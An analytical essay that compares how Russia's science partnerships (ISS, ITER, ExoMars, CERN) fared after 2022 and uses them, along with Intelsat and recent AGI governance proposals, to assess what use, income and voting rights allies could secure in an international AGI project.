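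### Why neither side could run the Station alone

The Station has a Russian segment and a segment that the other four partners run together. Thin air in orbit slows the Station, so it gradually sinks. In early 2022 it relied on Russian engines, mainly those of visiting Progress cargo ships, to push it back up. American gyroscopes normally keep it pointing the right way, but Russian thrusters have to assist when the gyroscopes reach their limit. In return, American solar panels supply some of the Russian segment's electricity.

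The segments also need people who know how to run them. At least one American and one Russian must be aboard at all times, according to *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030*, a 2026 SpacePolicyOnline article.

On the day of the invasion, President Joe Biden said American sanctions would degrade Russia's space programme. Dmitry Rogozin, then head of Roscosmos, asked who would save the Station from falling on the United States or Europe if Washington blocked cooperation. In April he said normal cooperation depended on sanctions being lifted completely. But Russian ships kept raising the Station's orbit, and on 30 March a Soyuz capsule brought the American astronaut Mark Vande Hei home as planned.

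Rogozin's threat was hard to carry out because Russia had no other station, and its own segment would have fallen with the rest. The United States also began to reduce its dependence on Russia. An American cargo ship, Cygnus, raised the Station's orbit in June 2022, and SpaceX's Dragon has since done so too.

### The seat exchange and the exit that didn't happen

In July 2022 NASA and Roscosmos agreed to carry each other's crew members without payment, a barter between near equals. Between the end of the Shuttle in 2011 and SpaceX's first crewed flights in 2020, NASA had no American vehicle to offer in return, so it paid Russia for seats.

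The exchange puts one Russian on each American capsule so that both segments keep a trained operator if Soyuz is grounded. If every Russian flew on Soyuz, a fault that grounded it might soon leave no one aboard to run the Russian segment. Soyuz faults were a real risk. That December, a Soyuz docked at the Station lost its coolant, and Russia had to send up an empty replacement.

Less than two weeks after the agreement, Rogozin's successor, Yuri Borisov, told President Vladimir Putin that Russia would leave the Station "after 2024". He gave no date, and Russia did not send the written notice that starts the treaty's one-year withdrawal period. In 2023 the Russian government approved operating its segment until 2028, according to TASS's *ISS partners decide to extend station operations until 2030*. Europe and Japan had already agreed to continue until 2030, and Canada did so the same year.

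In July 2026, Russia also agreed to operate the Station through 2030. Its government said that it and the United States had a joint plan to end flights in late 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). Roscosmos's current head, Dmitry Bakanov, wants to coordinate the Station's retirement with the deployment of Russia's own station, whose first module is due in 2028. A Russian threat to leave would be more believable once that station could house a crew.

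It is less clear how long the seat exchange will last. Ревтов (2026) reported in *NASA и «Роскосмос» могут продлить соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС* that Dana Weigel, who manages the Station for NASA, spoke in August 2026 of extending it by a year or a year and a half. Bakanov said in October that it now ran to 2030. A NASA spokesman confirmed in November that the flights would continue, but he gave no end date in the remarks quoted in Profile.ru's *Соглашение с Роскосмосом о перекрестных полетах на МКС продлено до 2030 года, подтвердили в NASA* (2026).

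NASA and Roscosmos need each other but don't always agree. Air has leaked for years from a tunnel in the Russian segment, and the agencies dispute how serious the leaks are. In June 2026, five of the seven crew members took shelter in a Dragon capsule while the other two prepared for extensive repairs. Roscosmos then decided to apply more sealant instead, and the problem remains. Because Russia controls its own modules, NASA can argue for a repair but can't order one, even though a failure would endanger its astronauts.

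### What Russia still owed ITER

The heaviest Russian component was poloidal field coil 1, a ring-shaped magnet that sits at the top of the reactor and helps to shape the plasma. It is nine metres across and weighs about 160 tonnes. Europe was responsible for the other five poloidal field coils. Russia was also making eight gyrotrons, a third of the number ITER needs, to heat the plasma with electromagnetic waves. It had to supply electrical equipment and parts of the reactor's inner wall too.

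The coil was supposed to leave St Petersburg in May 2022, but ITER could not find a ship to carry it. The EU had restricted Russian-registered ships' access to its ports. Leonardo Biagioni, a finance official at Fusion for Energy, Europe's domestic agency, said in July that some shipments had stopped and that sanctions would "most likely" delay the project. ITER's spokesman disagreed and said there had been "remarkably little effect" from the war, according to Science|Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia* (2022).

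The spokesman was right about the coil, at least. It left on 1 November 2022 and reached the site on 10 February 2023 (ITER, *Russian coil delivered*). The delay did not hold up assembly because workers were not due to install the coil for several years. Road deliveries arrived only weeks late, and Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, planned to send about 50 trailers of electrical equipment in 2023 (Rosatom 2023).

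Payments were probably a smaller problem than transport. According to ITER, members deliver about nine-tenths of their contributions in kind. If that holds for Russia, its cash payments are less than 1% of the total construction cost. The EU's Court of Auditors nevertheless warned in November 2022 that Russia's role could cause delays and extra costs. According to Science|Business, Fusion for Energy replied that Russia would try to "find a solution" for both its components and its cash. This suggests that sanctions had made ordinary payment difficult, but the agency did not describe the solution.

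EU law allowed this cooperation to continue. The EU had exempted ITER from its sanctions on Russia before the 2022 invasion. The version of the sanctions in force in June 2023 banned public support for Russian state bodies, but still made exceptions for "intergovernmental cooperation in space programmes" and for cooperation under the ITER agreement (European Union, 2023). Without these exceptions, Europe could have forbidden work that its own treaty required.

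### Could ITER's members have removed Russia?

Ukraine's Council of Young Scientists called for a ban on Russia's participation in ITER. In March 2022 Jan Panek, a senior European Commission official, told the European Parliament that no provision allowed the members to exclude another member. A White House spokesperson said the same that summer, according to Ambrose, of the American Institute of Physics. The ITER agreement lets a member withdraw but has no clause for expelling one. Adding one would require an amendment ratified by every member, including Russia.

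Panek thought some form of sanction was technically possible but would be difficult to agree on, because China and India had not condemned the invasion. Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea had all imposed sanctions on Russia, and under ITER's draft voting rules of 2006 they together have six of the nine votes during construction. That is just enough for an ordinary decision, so the votes may not have been the main obstacle. The four could, for example, have refused to approve Russian candidates for senior posts.

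ITER's other members could not have done much more by vote. Under the ITER agreement, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, the Council cannot take manufacturing work away from a member without that member's consent. The other members would have needed Russia's agreement to have a Japanese company make Russia's remaining gyrotrons.

The Council does not appear to have tried. It met in June 2022 without discussing Ukraine, and a spokesman told Science|Business that Russia's involvement had not changed. ITER has since added to its ties with Russia. In June 2026 it signed a cooperation agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, a Russian nuclear research centre, and in July it received Russia's science minister, according to ITER's *Member visit* (2026). Joint work may include training tokamak operators.

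The EU could still have cut off much of what it sends to Russia on its own without breaking the ITER agreement, because national export controls override the treaty. Panek also suggested limiting the role of Russian companies in Europe's contribution. By September 2026 the EU was treating fusion as a strategic priority but still relied on Russian expertise and technology, a dilemma Euronews described in *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026). The EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, had recently visited the site and called ITER essential to Europe's energy independence, according to Digi24's *Moscova rămâne în proiectul ITER, în ciuda sancțiunilor europene*.

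Russia had its own reasons to stay in ITER. Anatoly Krasilnikov, who runs Russia's ITER agency, told TASS that a country that quit the project by itself would isolate its researchers from world science. By 2022 Russia had also paid for most of a large magnet that had no use outside the project.

### The partnerships that ended

ExoMars was a joint mission to look for signs of past life on Mars. Europe had built a rover, Rosalind Franklin, which was to leave in September 2022 on a Russian rocket and land on a Russian platform. ESA suspended the cooperation in March 2022 and ended it in July. It then had to find another rocket and build a European lander, with help from NASA, for a launch no earlier than 2028.

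ESA gave up a nearly finished mission even though it had no substitute ready and EU law did not force it to. The sanctions had an exception for the mission's hydrazine fuel, subject to government approval, and that exception was still in the text a year after the mission ended.

CERN depended less on Russia than the ISS and ITER did. Russia was an observer there, not a member, under a cooperation agreement signed in 2019. In March 2022 CERN suspended Russia's observer status and stopped exchanging money, materials and staff. In June its member states decided not to renew the agreement when it expired at the end of 2024. More than 1,000 Russian scientists were working on CERN's experiments, but it could run its accelerators without them. It kept some ties through a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation based near Moscow.

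By June 2022, two European X-ray laboratories, the European XFEL in Germany and the ESRF in France, had frozen joint work with Russian institutions but had not expelled Russia. Russia, which paid 6% of the ESRF's budget, thus remained a member of both laboratories but lost most of the benefits of membership.

### Which explanation fits the cases

| Partnership | Russia's legal position | Did the others need Russian hardware? | What happened |
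|---|---|---|---|
| Space Station | Treaty partner | Yes, continuously | Continued |
| ITER | Treaty member | Yes, for assembly over several years | Continued |
| ExoMars | Agreement between space agencies | Yes, for launch and landing | Ended in 2022 |
| CERN | Observer with an expiring agreement | Not to keep operating | Agreement expired in 2024 |
| XFEL and ESRF | Member | Not to keep operating | Joint work frozen in 2022 |

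**Low military value** does not explain why some partnerships survived and others failed, because all of these projects were civilian. If anything, ExoMars was further from military use than the Station, which depends on large rockets, or ITER, to which Russia contributes through Rosatom, also a maker of nuclear warheads. Low military value may have been necessary for cooperation to continue, but we can't tell from these cases because none had high military value.

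Physical interdependence explains the Station partnership's survival well, but the ExoMars partnership was just as interdependent and still ended. ESA could store its ExoMars rover and wait, but the Station had people aboard and was always losing altitude, so its partners could not pause operations for six years while they replaced what Russia had provided.

Lack of a substitute therefore matters most when the work can't wait. It only partly explains why the ITER partnership survived. Europe was responsible for five similar magnets, and other members were supplying two-thirds of the gyrotrons, so they could probably have replaced most of the Russian parts eventually. But they would have paid twice for a coil that was almost ready to ship, for a project already late and over budget.

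**Treaty form** fits the table better at first sight, since both surviving partnerships had a treaty, while ExoMars and CERN depended on weaker agreements. It directly affected US policy in June 2022, when the White House decided to wind down research with Russian state institutions but exempted partnerships that binding international agreements required. But XFEL and the ESRF show that governments can stop working with a member without changing its legal rights.

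Two conditions together separate the partnerships that survived from those that failed, though no single explanation does. In both the Station and ITER, Russia had a place that the other partners could not lawfully take away, and it was still supplying hardware that they needed. Russia met only the hardware condition in ExoMars, only the membership condition in XFEL and the ESRF, and neither at CERN. With so few cases, this could be a coincidence.

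European Pravda's *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026) puts much more weight on political will. It accepts that CERN and ITER differ legally, but argues that CERN's decision shows that the main constraint is institutions' willingness to act. This is at least partly right, because the EU could have chosen not to exempt ITER. But the EU's willingness may depend on what it needs from Russia. According to MLex's *Russia’s nuclear industry remains the EU’s sanctions exception*, the EU has left the whole nuclear sector out of its sanctions because it depends deeply on Russian supplies, including fuel for Soviet-designed reactors. That dependence has little to do with fusion, but ITER may have benefited from it.

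An ally that belonged to an AGI project without making a continuing contribution could end up like Russia at the ESRF, still a member but cut off from the work. It would be safer if it supplied something the project kept needing, as Europe does with its Orion service modules.

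## Would partners in an AGI project need votes as well as use?

An ally could hold three kinds of rights in an AGI project. A right of **use** could entitle it to a percentage of the inference compute. A right to **income** would entitle it to a share of what the project earns by selling access to its models. **Decision rights** would cover what the project trains, when it releases a model and who may run the model.

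The Space Station's partners each get a percentage of its use, but an American chair can break deadlocks. ITER's members also have weighted votes. Neither project was meant to make a profit. Some AGI proposals cite Intelsat, the satellite venture, as a precedent for combining use, votes and a share of profits.

### How a partner could get its full 10% and still lose

Suppose the Netherlands has a guaranteed 10% of the project's inference compute but no vote. The project finishes a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The Dutch government asks for three months to repair the systems that run its ports and hospitals before anyone else can use the model. The United States, worried about a Chinese rival, puts the model on sale at once.

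The Netherlands gets its 10% on the first day, but some of the other customers are criminals. The Netherlands could spend its whole share on repairs and still be attacked before finishing them. A 10% share of the sales income would bring in some money, though perhaps not enough to cover the damage.

The United States could also publish the model weights, which would leave Dutch companies with little advantage over competitors from countries that had contributed nothing. Or it could train the model to favour American interests, in which case Dutch officials who relied on it in a trade dispute would get worse advice. In all these cases the United States would have kept its promise of 10%.

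Allies have already lost access to a model through a decision they had no part in. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 model because of a US export-control order, although it disputed the security concerns behind the order (Montti 2026, *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections*). Anton Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* (2026) that the government acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and did not seriously consider the effect on allies. Those allies were only customers, and the United States might be more careful with partners that had a treaty. But a 10% share of a model would still be worthless to a partner if nobody were allowed to run the model.

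### How Intelsat shared out its votes

Intelsat's members invested capital, paid to use the satellites and earned a return on their investment. They also got free access to the technology, and a share of the contracts if their companies were competitive on price and quality. Their votes depended on how much they used the system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes this arrangement.

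In 1962 Congress set up COMSAT, a private company that was to build a global satellite system with other countries. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements two years later. They estimated each country's use of the system from its international telephone traffic. They also counted long domestic calls, such as those to places like Hawaii and Guam, which raised the American figure. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes.

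Countries that joined later could hold no more than 17% between them, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion to make room. The United States was guaranteed at least 50.5%, so the others could never outvote it. (The starting figure was probably closer to 61%, since taking 17% off 60.1% leaves just under 50%.)

The United States needed another 12.5% of the votes, on top of its own majority, for fourteen kinds of important decision. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so it had to persuade at least some of the Europeans. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. The United States could then go ahead with the support of its three non-European allies, so Europe could delay a launch but not block it permanently. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

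The Europeans accepted these terms because they lacked the technology to build a rival system. In exchange for the early American majority, they got a promise to renegotiate. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position in the later talks.

Those talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the satellites. COMSAT, which had managed the system from the start, had to hand management over to Intelsat by 1979. The members also gained an assembly with one vote per country and a procedure for setting up separate regional systems. Intelsat later lost business to such systems and to fibre-optic cables, and became a private company in 2001.

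The United States had already got what it most wanted from Intelsat by the time it gave up its majority. The telephone company AT&T had planned a network of moving satellites that would mainly have served rich countries. The US government wanted satellites that stayed above a fixed point on Earth and could also serve poorer countries cheaply, partly to compete with the Soviet Union for influence there. Intelsat chose the satellites the government wanted and covered the globe by 1969.

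Allies that accepted a similar bargain for AGI might gain votes only after the project had made its most important decisions. They would also be betting that the American lead would shrink. Forethought acknowledges that if the lead grew instead, the United States might be less willing to give up influence later.

### The plan for an "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill uses this history to make a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. He expects many of the details to be wrong but gives them so that others can test the idea.

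MacAskill's plan has nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to the chip supply. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later as an ordinary member.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that don't attack members or train very large models without permission. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among the countries and half by population. Other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

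Members would receive profits in proportion to their investment, and governments would also receive votes. They could buy advanced chips and access to some of the models, but they would have no fixed percentage of the project's computing power. Space Station partners, by contrast, have fixed percentages of use and receive no profits.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, including which company builds the AI, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and how to amend the treaty. Allies would also have a say in the principles that govern the AI's behaviour, such as a rule that it must not be loyal to any one country or person. Forethought argues that limiting allied influence to a few decisions makes the project more acceptable to the United States and less bureaucratic.

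The plan also tries to stop the United States from ignoring a vote it has lost. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The founders would also share custody of the encrypted weights.

### What the United States could decide with 52%

If all the equity carried votes, the three possible rules would work as follows.

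| Rule | Share needed | Can the US pass a proposal alone? | Extra votes the US needs | Votes the others need to block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | More than 50% | Yes | None | They can't |
| Two-thirds | 66.7% | No | 14.7% | More than 33.3% |
| Three-quarters | 75% | No | 23% | More than 25% |

The United States could block any proposal under all three rules, because the others have only 48% of the votes between them. Under a two-thirds rule, it could pass a proposal with the support of all eight other founders, which would bring it to 67%. It could also get the extra votes without any of them, from countries in good standing and governments that bought equity later.

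MacAskill's main proposal prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree. That means six of the nine, so any four could block a major decision. His draft treaty leaves out this requirement, and an ally should want it restored.

The rule against company votes makes the omission more serious. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes. The United States would then have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, enough to pass a two-thirds vote alone. Under a three-quarters rule, it would still need about six more votes.

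The reserved 10% may not carry votes either, since the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. In that case the United States would have 52 votes out of 67, or 77.6%, and could pass even a three-quarters vote alone. The original Intelsat avoided this problem by requiring a fixed number of votes from other members in addition to the American votes. Allies negotiating over AGI could ask for the same rule, so that the United States would always need some of their votes.

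Even with that rule, the United States could decide some important matters alone. The list of major decisions does not include how to divide computing power between training and use, or the price that members pay for access. The United States could therefore leave allies with very little capacity without needing their votes.

A blocking vote also can't keep a model running. If the United States wanted to switch off a model that the allies relied on, their 48% could not stop it under a simple majority. The US government might also act outside the project by using export controls as it did with Fable 5. The allies could threaten to shut down the data centres, but shutting them down would not restore the allies' access.

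### Shares for investors, access for allies

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), describes a model that relies on companies instead of a new international organisation. One or more AGI companies would sell shares to investors around the world, including foreign governments. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them or tax them punitively. Bostrom considers the present system a rough version of this model, because investors in many countries can already buy shares in several of the companies involved.

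Shares can separate income from control. In Bostrom's illustration, every share earns a part of the profits, but a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share a thousand. Anyone could buy Class A shares, but the other classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI, with Class C going to key parties as founder shares. He also suggests that the company might cap each foreign country's holding, for example at 20%.

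Suppose the company has 990 Class A shares and 10 Class C shares, and an ally buys 100 of the Class A shares. The ally gets 10% of the profits but only 0.9% of the votes, while the owners of the Class C shares get 1% of the profits and 91% of the votes. An ally offered a tenth of such a company would need to know which class of shares it was being offered.

Bostrom's main argument for shares is that they have stronger legal protection than a treaty. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, and the other countries then have no remedy in American courts. But the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it. This protects an ally's income better than it protects its use of the AI or its votes. Bostrom concedes that the United States might restrict sales of the best AI abroad, so an ally could earn profits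 from a model it wasn't allowed to use. Existing security reviews can also limit foreign investors' votes and access to information.

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes a partnership that gives allies access but no votes. Its likely members are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European countries, together with AI companies. They would pay for a large cluster of chips in the United States and train a model on it. Allies could then use the model remotely, or approved organisations in each country could receive a copy of the weights.

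Belfield considers several voting systems, including consensus, one vote per country, and extra votes for larger contributors. He thinks they all risk either deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He thinks the US government would more likely make the decisions after informing or consulting the others. He compares this to the Joint Strike Fighter, an American-led combat aircraft programme in which allies have limited access and the United States benefits most.

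The allies would still have some influence because they could withdraw. The partnership would begin with a pilot and then decide separately whether to pay for each new generation of chips, roughly every one or two years. An ally that disliked an American decision could refuse to fund the next stage.

This threat would weaken as the partnership grew. In a later stage, chipmakers might for a time sell their most advanced chips only to the partnership. An ally that left then could lose access to the model and the chance to buy the chips needed to build another. Under Belfield's plan, allies would therefore have the most bargaining power at the start, when they knew least about what the project would do.

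### Projects without the United States

CERN-style proposals give the participating countries more control, but they usually need another source of money and chips. One such proposal is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), whose 29 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. It calls for countries that can't stay at the frontier alone to build models together, without the United States or China, and draws on both CERN and Airbus, the European aircraft maker.

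Abecassis and colleagues think that countries which only buy AI from a frontier state risk getting worse service, getting unfavourable terms or losing access entirely. Members of the partnership they propose would have guaranteed access to its models, with licences either equal for all members or proportional to their contributions. Governments would supervise the project and appointed leaders would run it, but the proposal doesn't include a voting formula.

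Bostrom doubts that a CERN for AGI could work as fast as a company or keep its secrets with staff from many countries. It would also need a lot of public money. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and its computing cluster $20.6 billion. Leicht estimates that a project able to compete at the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years. His figure is much higher partly because it covers everything a frontier developer needs, including several years of experiments, staff and data centres.

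Leicht's coalition would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later. Member governments would own the resulting company, and limits on withdrawing their money would discourage them from accepting a better offer from Washington. He knows that some readers will take the plan as proof that the idea is impossible.

Other countries could help pay for Leicht's project in return for guaranteed access, one level below that of members. He would deny them full voting rights to keep decision-making effective, even though he proposed the project because allies have no say over American AI.

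The proposals divide the three rights as follows.

| Proposal | Use | Income | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Members may buy access, with no fixed share | In proportion to investment | Votes by equity, with 52% for the US |
| Open global investment | Customers buy it, subject to US law | In proportion to shares | Depends on the class of share |
| Allied partnership | Remote access or a licensed copy | Left to negotiation | The US decides after consultation |
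| Multinational partnership | Guaranteed to members | May depend on contributions | No voting formula |
| The Moonshot | Guaranteed to members, with a lower level for outside funders | Member governments own equity | Outside funders lack full votes |

Some proposals mainly concern decisions that would apply to everyone's AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would restrict AI development. The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions, while allies such as Japan would start without a seat.

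A later paper, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), considers a joint global project as a condition for ending restrictions on frontier AI. It notes that if one particular country had to join the project before the restrictions could end, that country would have considerable influence over how long they lasted. An essential partner could thus have an effective veto without any votes.

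### Is a share of use enough?

The need to act quickly is a good reason not to give allies votes. A model might develop a dangerous ability within days, and a council of nine governments could take weeks to agree on a response. Bostrom compares AGI development to a military campaign, in which commanders have to use their own judgement as events change.

MacAskill proposes letting the United States make routine decisions and holding votes only on the few that matter most. Intelsat worked this way and reached global coverage five years after its founding. Its 60-day limit also kept some disputes from dragging on, although 60 days would be a long delay in AI. The supermajority requirement could apply only to releasing a model. Allies could then slow a release, but the United States could still pause a model immediately without their approval.

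The delay would still be harmful if a rival were close behind. Allies would not always vote together or for caution. One worried about accidents would welcome the delay, but one more worried about China might prefer to let the United States decide.

It is also unclear whether the United States would accept allied votes. It did so in Intelsat despite its large technological lead, partly because a cooperative project made better propaganda against the Soviet Union. AGI would matter much more to its armed forces than satellite technology did, so it might demand more control. But allies also have more to bargain with, because the United States depends on them for parts of the chip supply chain and did not depend on them for satellite technology.

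Supporters of use without votes can also point out that a percentage is easy to check. An ally can measure the computing hours it receives, while a promise of influence may mean only that its views are heard. However, when NASA cut the Station's crew, the partners kept their exact percentages and still lost most of the research time they expected. A guaranteed minimum amount of computing on the newest model would protect an ally better than a percentage alone. It would not have helped the Netherlands in the example above, because the harm came from other people's use.

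How much an ally needs a vote therefore depends on what it wants from the project. An ally that wants cheap scientific research or better public services might need only a firm right to use the AI. One that fears cyberattacks, or dependence on a model trained to serve another country, needs a vote on what the project releases and how the AI behaves. It would still need a separate guarantee of use, because the power to block releases doesn't give it a model to run.

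A small ally's vote would be worth little by itself. The eight other founders in MacAskill's plan would average less than 2% of the votes each, so any one of them might sensibly prefer a guaranteed 10% of the computing power. Their votes would matter if they acted together, especially if any four founders could block a major decision. The Europeans negotiated with the United States as a bloc over Intelsat for this reason, and MacAskill wants a small group of democracies to form a coalition before the talks on AGI begin.

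## What could an ally's share of an AGI project consist of?

A guaranteed percentage of the computing power is the closest equivalent to a Space Station partner's share. The United States could also promise allies access to the newest model, a copy of the weights or a data centre in their own country. It could pay them part of the income, send them research results or give their engineers places on the project.

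An ally comparing these offers would want to know whether the partners can divide the benefit, whether it can measure its share, and whether it needs American consent to use that share. It should also ask what it would have left after a serious quarrel with Washington.

| Form of share | Can partners divide it? | Can an ally measure it? | Can it use it without US consent? | What is left after a quarrel? |
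|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved inference compute | Yes | Yes, with access to usage records | No, if the chips are in the US | Nothing |
| Access to the newest model | All can have it | Poorly, since the US may keep a better version | No | Nothing |
| Copy of the weights | All can have one | Yes, by testing it | Yes, on its own chips | The copy, which ages |
| Data centre on allied soil | Yes, by site | Yes | Partly, as US rules follow the chips | The building and its present chips |
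| Revenue or equity | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts | Mostly | Probably a claim in court |
| Research and safety findings | All can have them | Poorly, since it can't see what is missing | Yes, once it has them | Whatever it has already received |
| Staff places | Yes | Yes | No | What the staff have learned |

### Who decides how much is left to share

The Station's partners divide only the resources left after running the Station itself. An AGI project would probably also set aside resources for training new models and testing their safety before dividing the rest.

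Suppose an ally negotiates 12.8%, which is Japan's share of the Station's power and crew time. If the project sets aside 60% of its computing power for training and safety, the ally gets 12.8% of the other 40%, or 5.1% of the total. If the set-aside rises to 80%, the ally gets 2.6%. In a project with a million chips, the ally's allocation would fall from about 51,000 chips to about 26,000 without the United States breaking its promise.

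Each further increase in the set-aside reduces the ally's remaining chips by a larger fraction. Raising it from 60% to 61% would cut them by a fortieth, while raising it from 80% to 81% would cut them by a twentieth. At 80%, the ally could get back to about 51,000 chips only if it renegotiated its share to 25.6% or the project doubled in size.

The United States might have good reasons for a large set-aside. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes a project under direct US government control, in which a board with legal authority from Congress approves or rejects the training of new models. She also wants the project to plan how it will use AI systems to do safety research, which could require a lot of computing power. An ally could hardly object to safety research, but it would struggle to tell whether all the work labeled as safety research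 really was.

Whoever decides the size of the set-aside controls the value of the share, so an ally should negotiate a limit on the set-aside at least as hard as it negotiates its own percentage. It could instead ask for 5.1% of the total before any deductions, so that a larger set-aside would come out of the other partners' computing power. It would still want a guaranteed minimum amount of computing power in case the United States built a smaller data centre than planned.

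The agreement would also need a unit of measurement, because an hour on an old chip is worth less than an hour on a new one. US export rules already use one, called total processing performance (TPP). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates 12 million TPP with about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 16,000 TPP per chip. But TPP measures a chip's maximum performance, so an ally would still have to check that its chips were available when it needed them.

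### Which model counts as the newest?

Computing power is of little use without a good model to run on it. Anthropic released Mythos 5, its strongest model for cybersecurity, on 9 June 2026, followed by version 5.1 on 1 September and version 5.2 by 1 December. An ally with a right only to Mythos 5 would have been two versions behind in less than six months.

Having an older model matters most where the ally has an opponent. The model can still find the software flaws it found before, but attackers with a newer model may find others. The older model might be good enough for years for translating documents or answering tax questions.

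A right to "the newest model" would not go out of date as a right to a named version would, but the United States could still satisfy it with a weaker product. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block many requests about cybersecurity and pass them to an older model. The United States could give an ally Fable, keep Mythos for its own agencies and truthfully say that both had the newest model.

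Access can also get worse without anyone withdrawing it. In June, Anthropic added a stricter classifier to Fable, and the company acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine programming.

An ally would therefore want the same version that US government agencies get, with the same safeguards and from the same date. The date matters because Anthropic has promised the US government expanded access to some models before their release. Anthropic has also promised it "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research, but did not publish the amount.

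### How allies lost access in 2026

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released both models, a US export-control order required it to cut off access to them for every foreign national, including those inside the United States and its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

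Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but this did not earn Britain an exemption. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that the British government asked for one and that Washington said there was "zero chance". Whether Britain made a formal request is uncertain, as the prime minister's spokesman told Politico that it had not, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026).

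American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. On 26 June the US government approved more than 100 companies and institutions to use it, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Their foreign employees could use the model without an export licence, while other organisations still needed one. So for a few days, a foreign engineer at an approved American company had better access than most allied governments. OpenAI was also limiting its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

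The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over giving more foreign partners access to Mythos.

In September, only vetted American organisations received Mythos 5.1 at first, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays a Financial Times report. Britain's safety testing institute did not get to test the model before release, which ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says had never happened before with an Anthropic model. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release that month, so an ally's access varied between companies.

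Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to exclude the institute, though nobody has confirmed this. The Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent review of how losing access to the newest models would affect Britain. By December, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.2 to vetted US public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

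Australia's security agencies were also shut out in June. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, has since argued for giving Australia and other close US intelligence partners priority access to the best US AI tools (Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*). Her support may help, but she can't guarantee access on her own.

None of these allies had a treaty right to the models, and Fable was unavailable for less than three weeks. But the June order shows how quickly the United States can cut off access to a model that runs on American companies' servers, and it applied even to the closest US intelligence partners.

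A contract with the developer would give an ally little protection. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) advises lawyers to reconsider clauses on export controls, suspension and events outside a supplier's control. Such clauses would often excuse a company that cut off its customers because the law required it. The ally would need a promise from the US government itself, with notice before any suspension. Washington would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, which would have covered the June order.

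### Why weights are easier to keep than computing power

Model weights, like ITER's magnet designs, can be copied for every partner, whereas only one partner can use a particular chip at a time. But the ease of copying weights would also make the United States reluctant to share them. It can stop an ally from using an American data centre, but it can't reliably delete a copy of the weights from an allied government's computers.

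A copy of the model would let the ally keep working after a quarrel, but only if the ally also had enough chips. Solicitors Journal notes that frontier models usually need hardware on the scale of a data centre. The ally would also be left with the last version it received, though it might improve that version itself if it had the staff and computing power.

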